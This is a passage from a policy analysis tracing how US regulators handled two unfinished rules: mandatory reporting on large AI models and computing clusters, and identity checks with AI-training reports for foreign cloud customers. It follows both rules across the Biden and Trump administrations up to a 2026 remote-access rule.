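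Comments were due by 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. In that time BIS issued the memory controls, the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule. It has not said why it did not finish the reporting rule. Lack of staff time is a likely reason, and Trump's promise to repeal Executive Order 14110 gave BIS little reason to put the rule ahead of chip controls that might appeal to him.

Biden's officials abandoned this binding AI rule even though it was short, affected few companies and was already in draft. Their choice suggests that they cared more about controlling chips than about preserving the domestic program of Executive Order 14110.

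Trump's regulatory freeze then stopped the work, and he revoked the 2023 order that had called for it. BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but it has no legal effect, and there is no public sign that anyone is preparing to finish it. A later administration could still use the Defense Production Act to propose requiring such reports again without a new law.

Companies now give the government some of this information voluntarily. Under testing agreements with five leading developers, officials can learn more about a model than they would from a questionnaire, since testers can use the model themselves. But a company can decline to sign, and the agreements cover only models. No voluntary program has replaced the reports on who owns the largest computing clusters. In this case Trump gave up the substance of the policy, a legal duty to report, even though there was no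 finished rule for him to cancel.

### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

The other proposal came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers check the identities of their foreign customers. Hackers had been renting American servers under false names, using them to attack American targets and closing the accounts before investigators caught up. Biden kept the order, and in September 2021 his Commerce Department asked for comments on how to carry it out.

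Biden added AI in Executive Order 14110, so the proposed rule that BIS published on 29 January 2024 combined two duties. Cloud providers would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and contact information, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report to the Commerce Department, generally within 15 days, when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks.

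BIS left the exact definition of such a model to later notices. The temporary definition in Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Very few foreign customers would have come near that threshold, but the identity checks would have applied to foreigners renting even a single small server. Most of the work of complying would therefore have come from the part of the rule that had nothing to do with AI.

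Cloud companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Supporters could reply that banks have long had to identify their customers without losing all their foreign business. BIS partly addressed the objections in its draft by exempting providers with good programs for detecting abuse from the identity checks.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for this rule than for the reporting rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, almost nine months before the inauguration, but BIS did not finish the rule and gave no reason. Industry objections may have slowed it. By the end of 2024, BIS was also writing conditions for trusted data centers into its chip rules, which addressed some of the same concern about who was using American computing power.

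Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the AI reports but left his own 2021 order in force. He cited that order in June 2025, when he amended Biden's cybersecurity order, and did not cancel it. His officials could therefore have finalized the proposed identity checks under the 2021 order. They do not appear to have done so, or to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

BIS returned to the problem in November 2026 with a remote-access rule that made chip sellers find out whether data centers were renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Biden's officials had intended the 2024 proposal to show them who was training large models on American clouds, whatever country the customers came from. The 2026 rule covers fewer customers but restricts them more, because Trump's officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from doing such training without a license.
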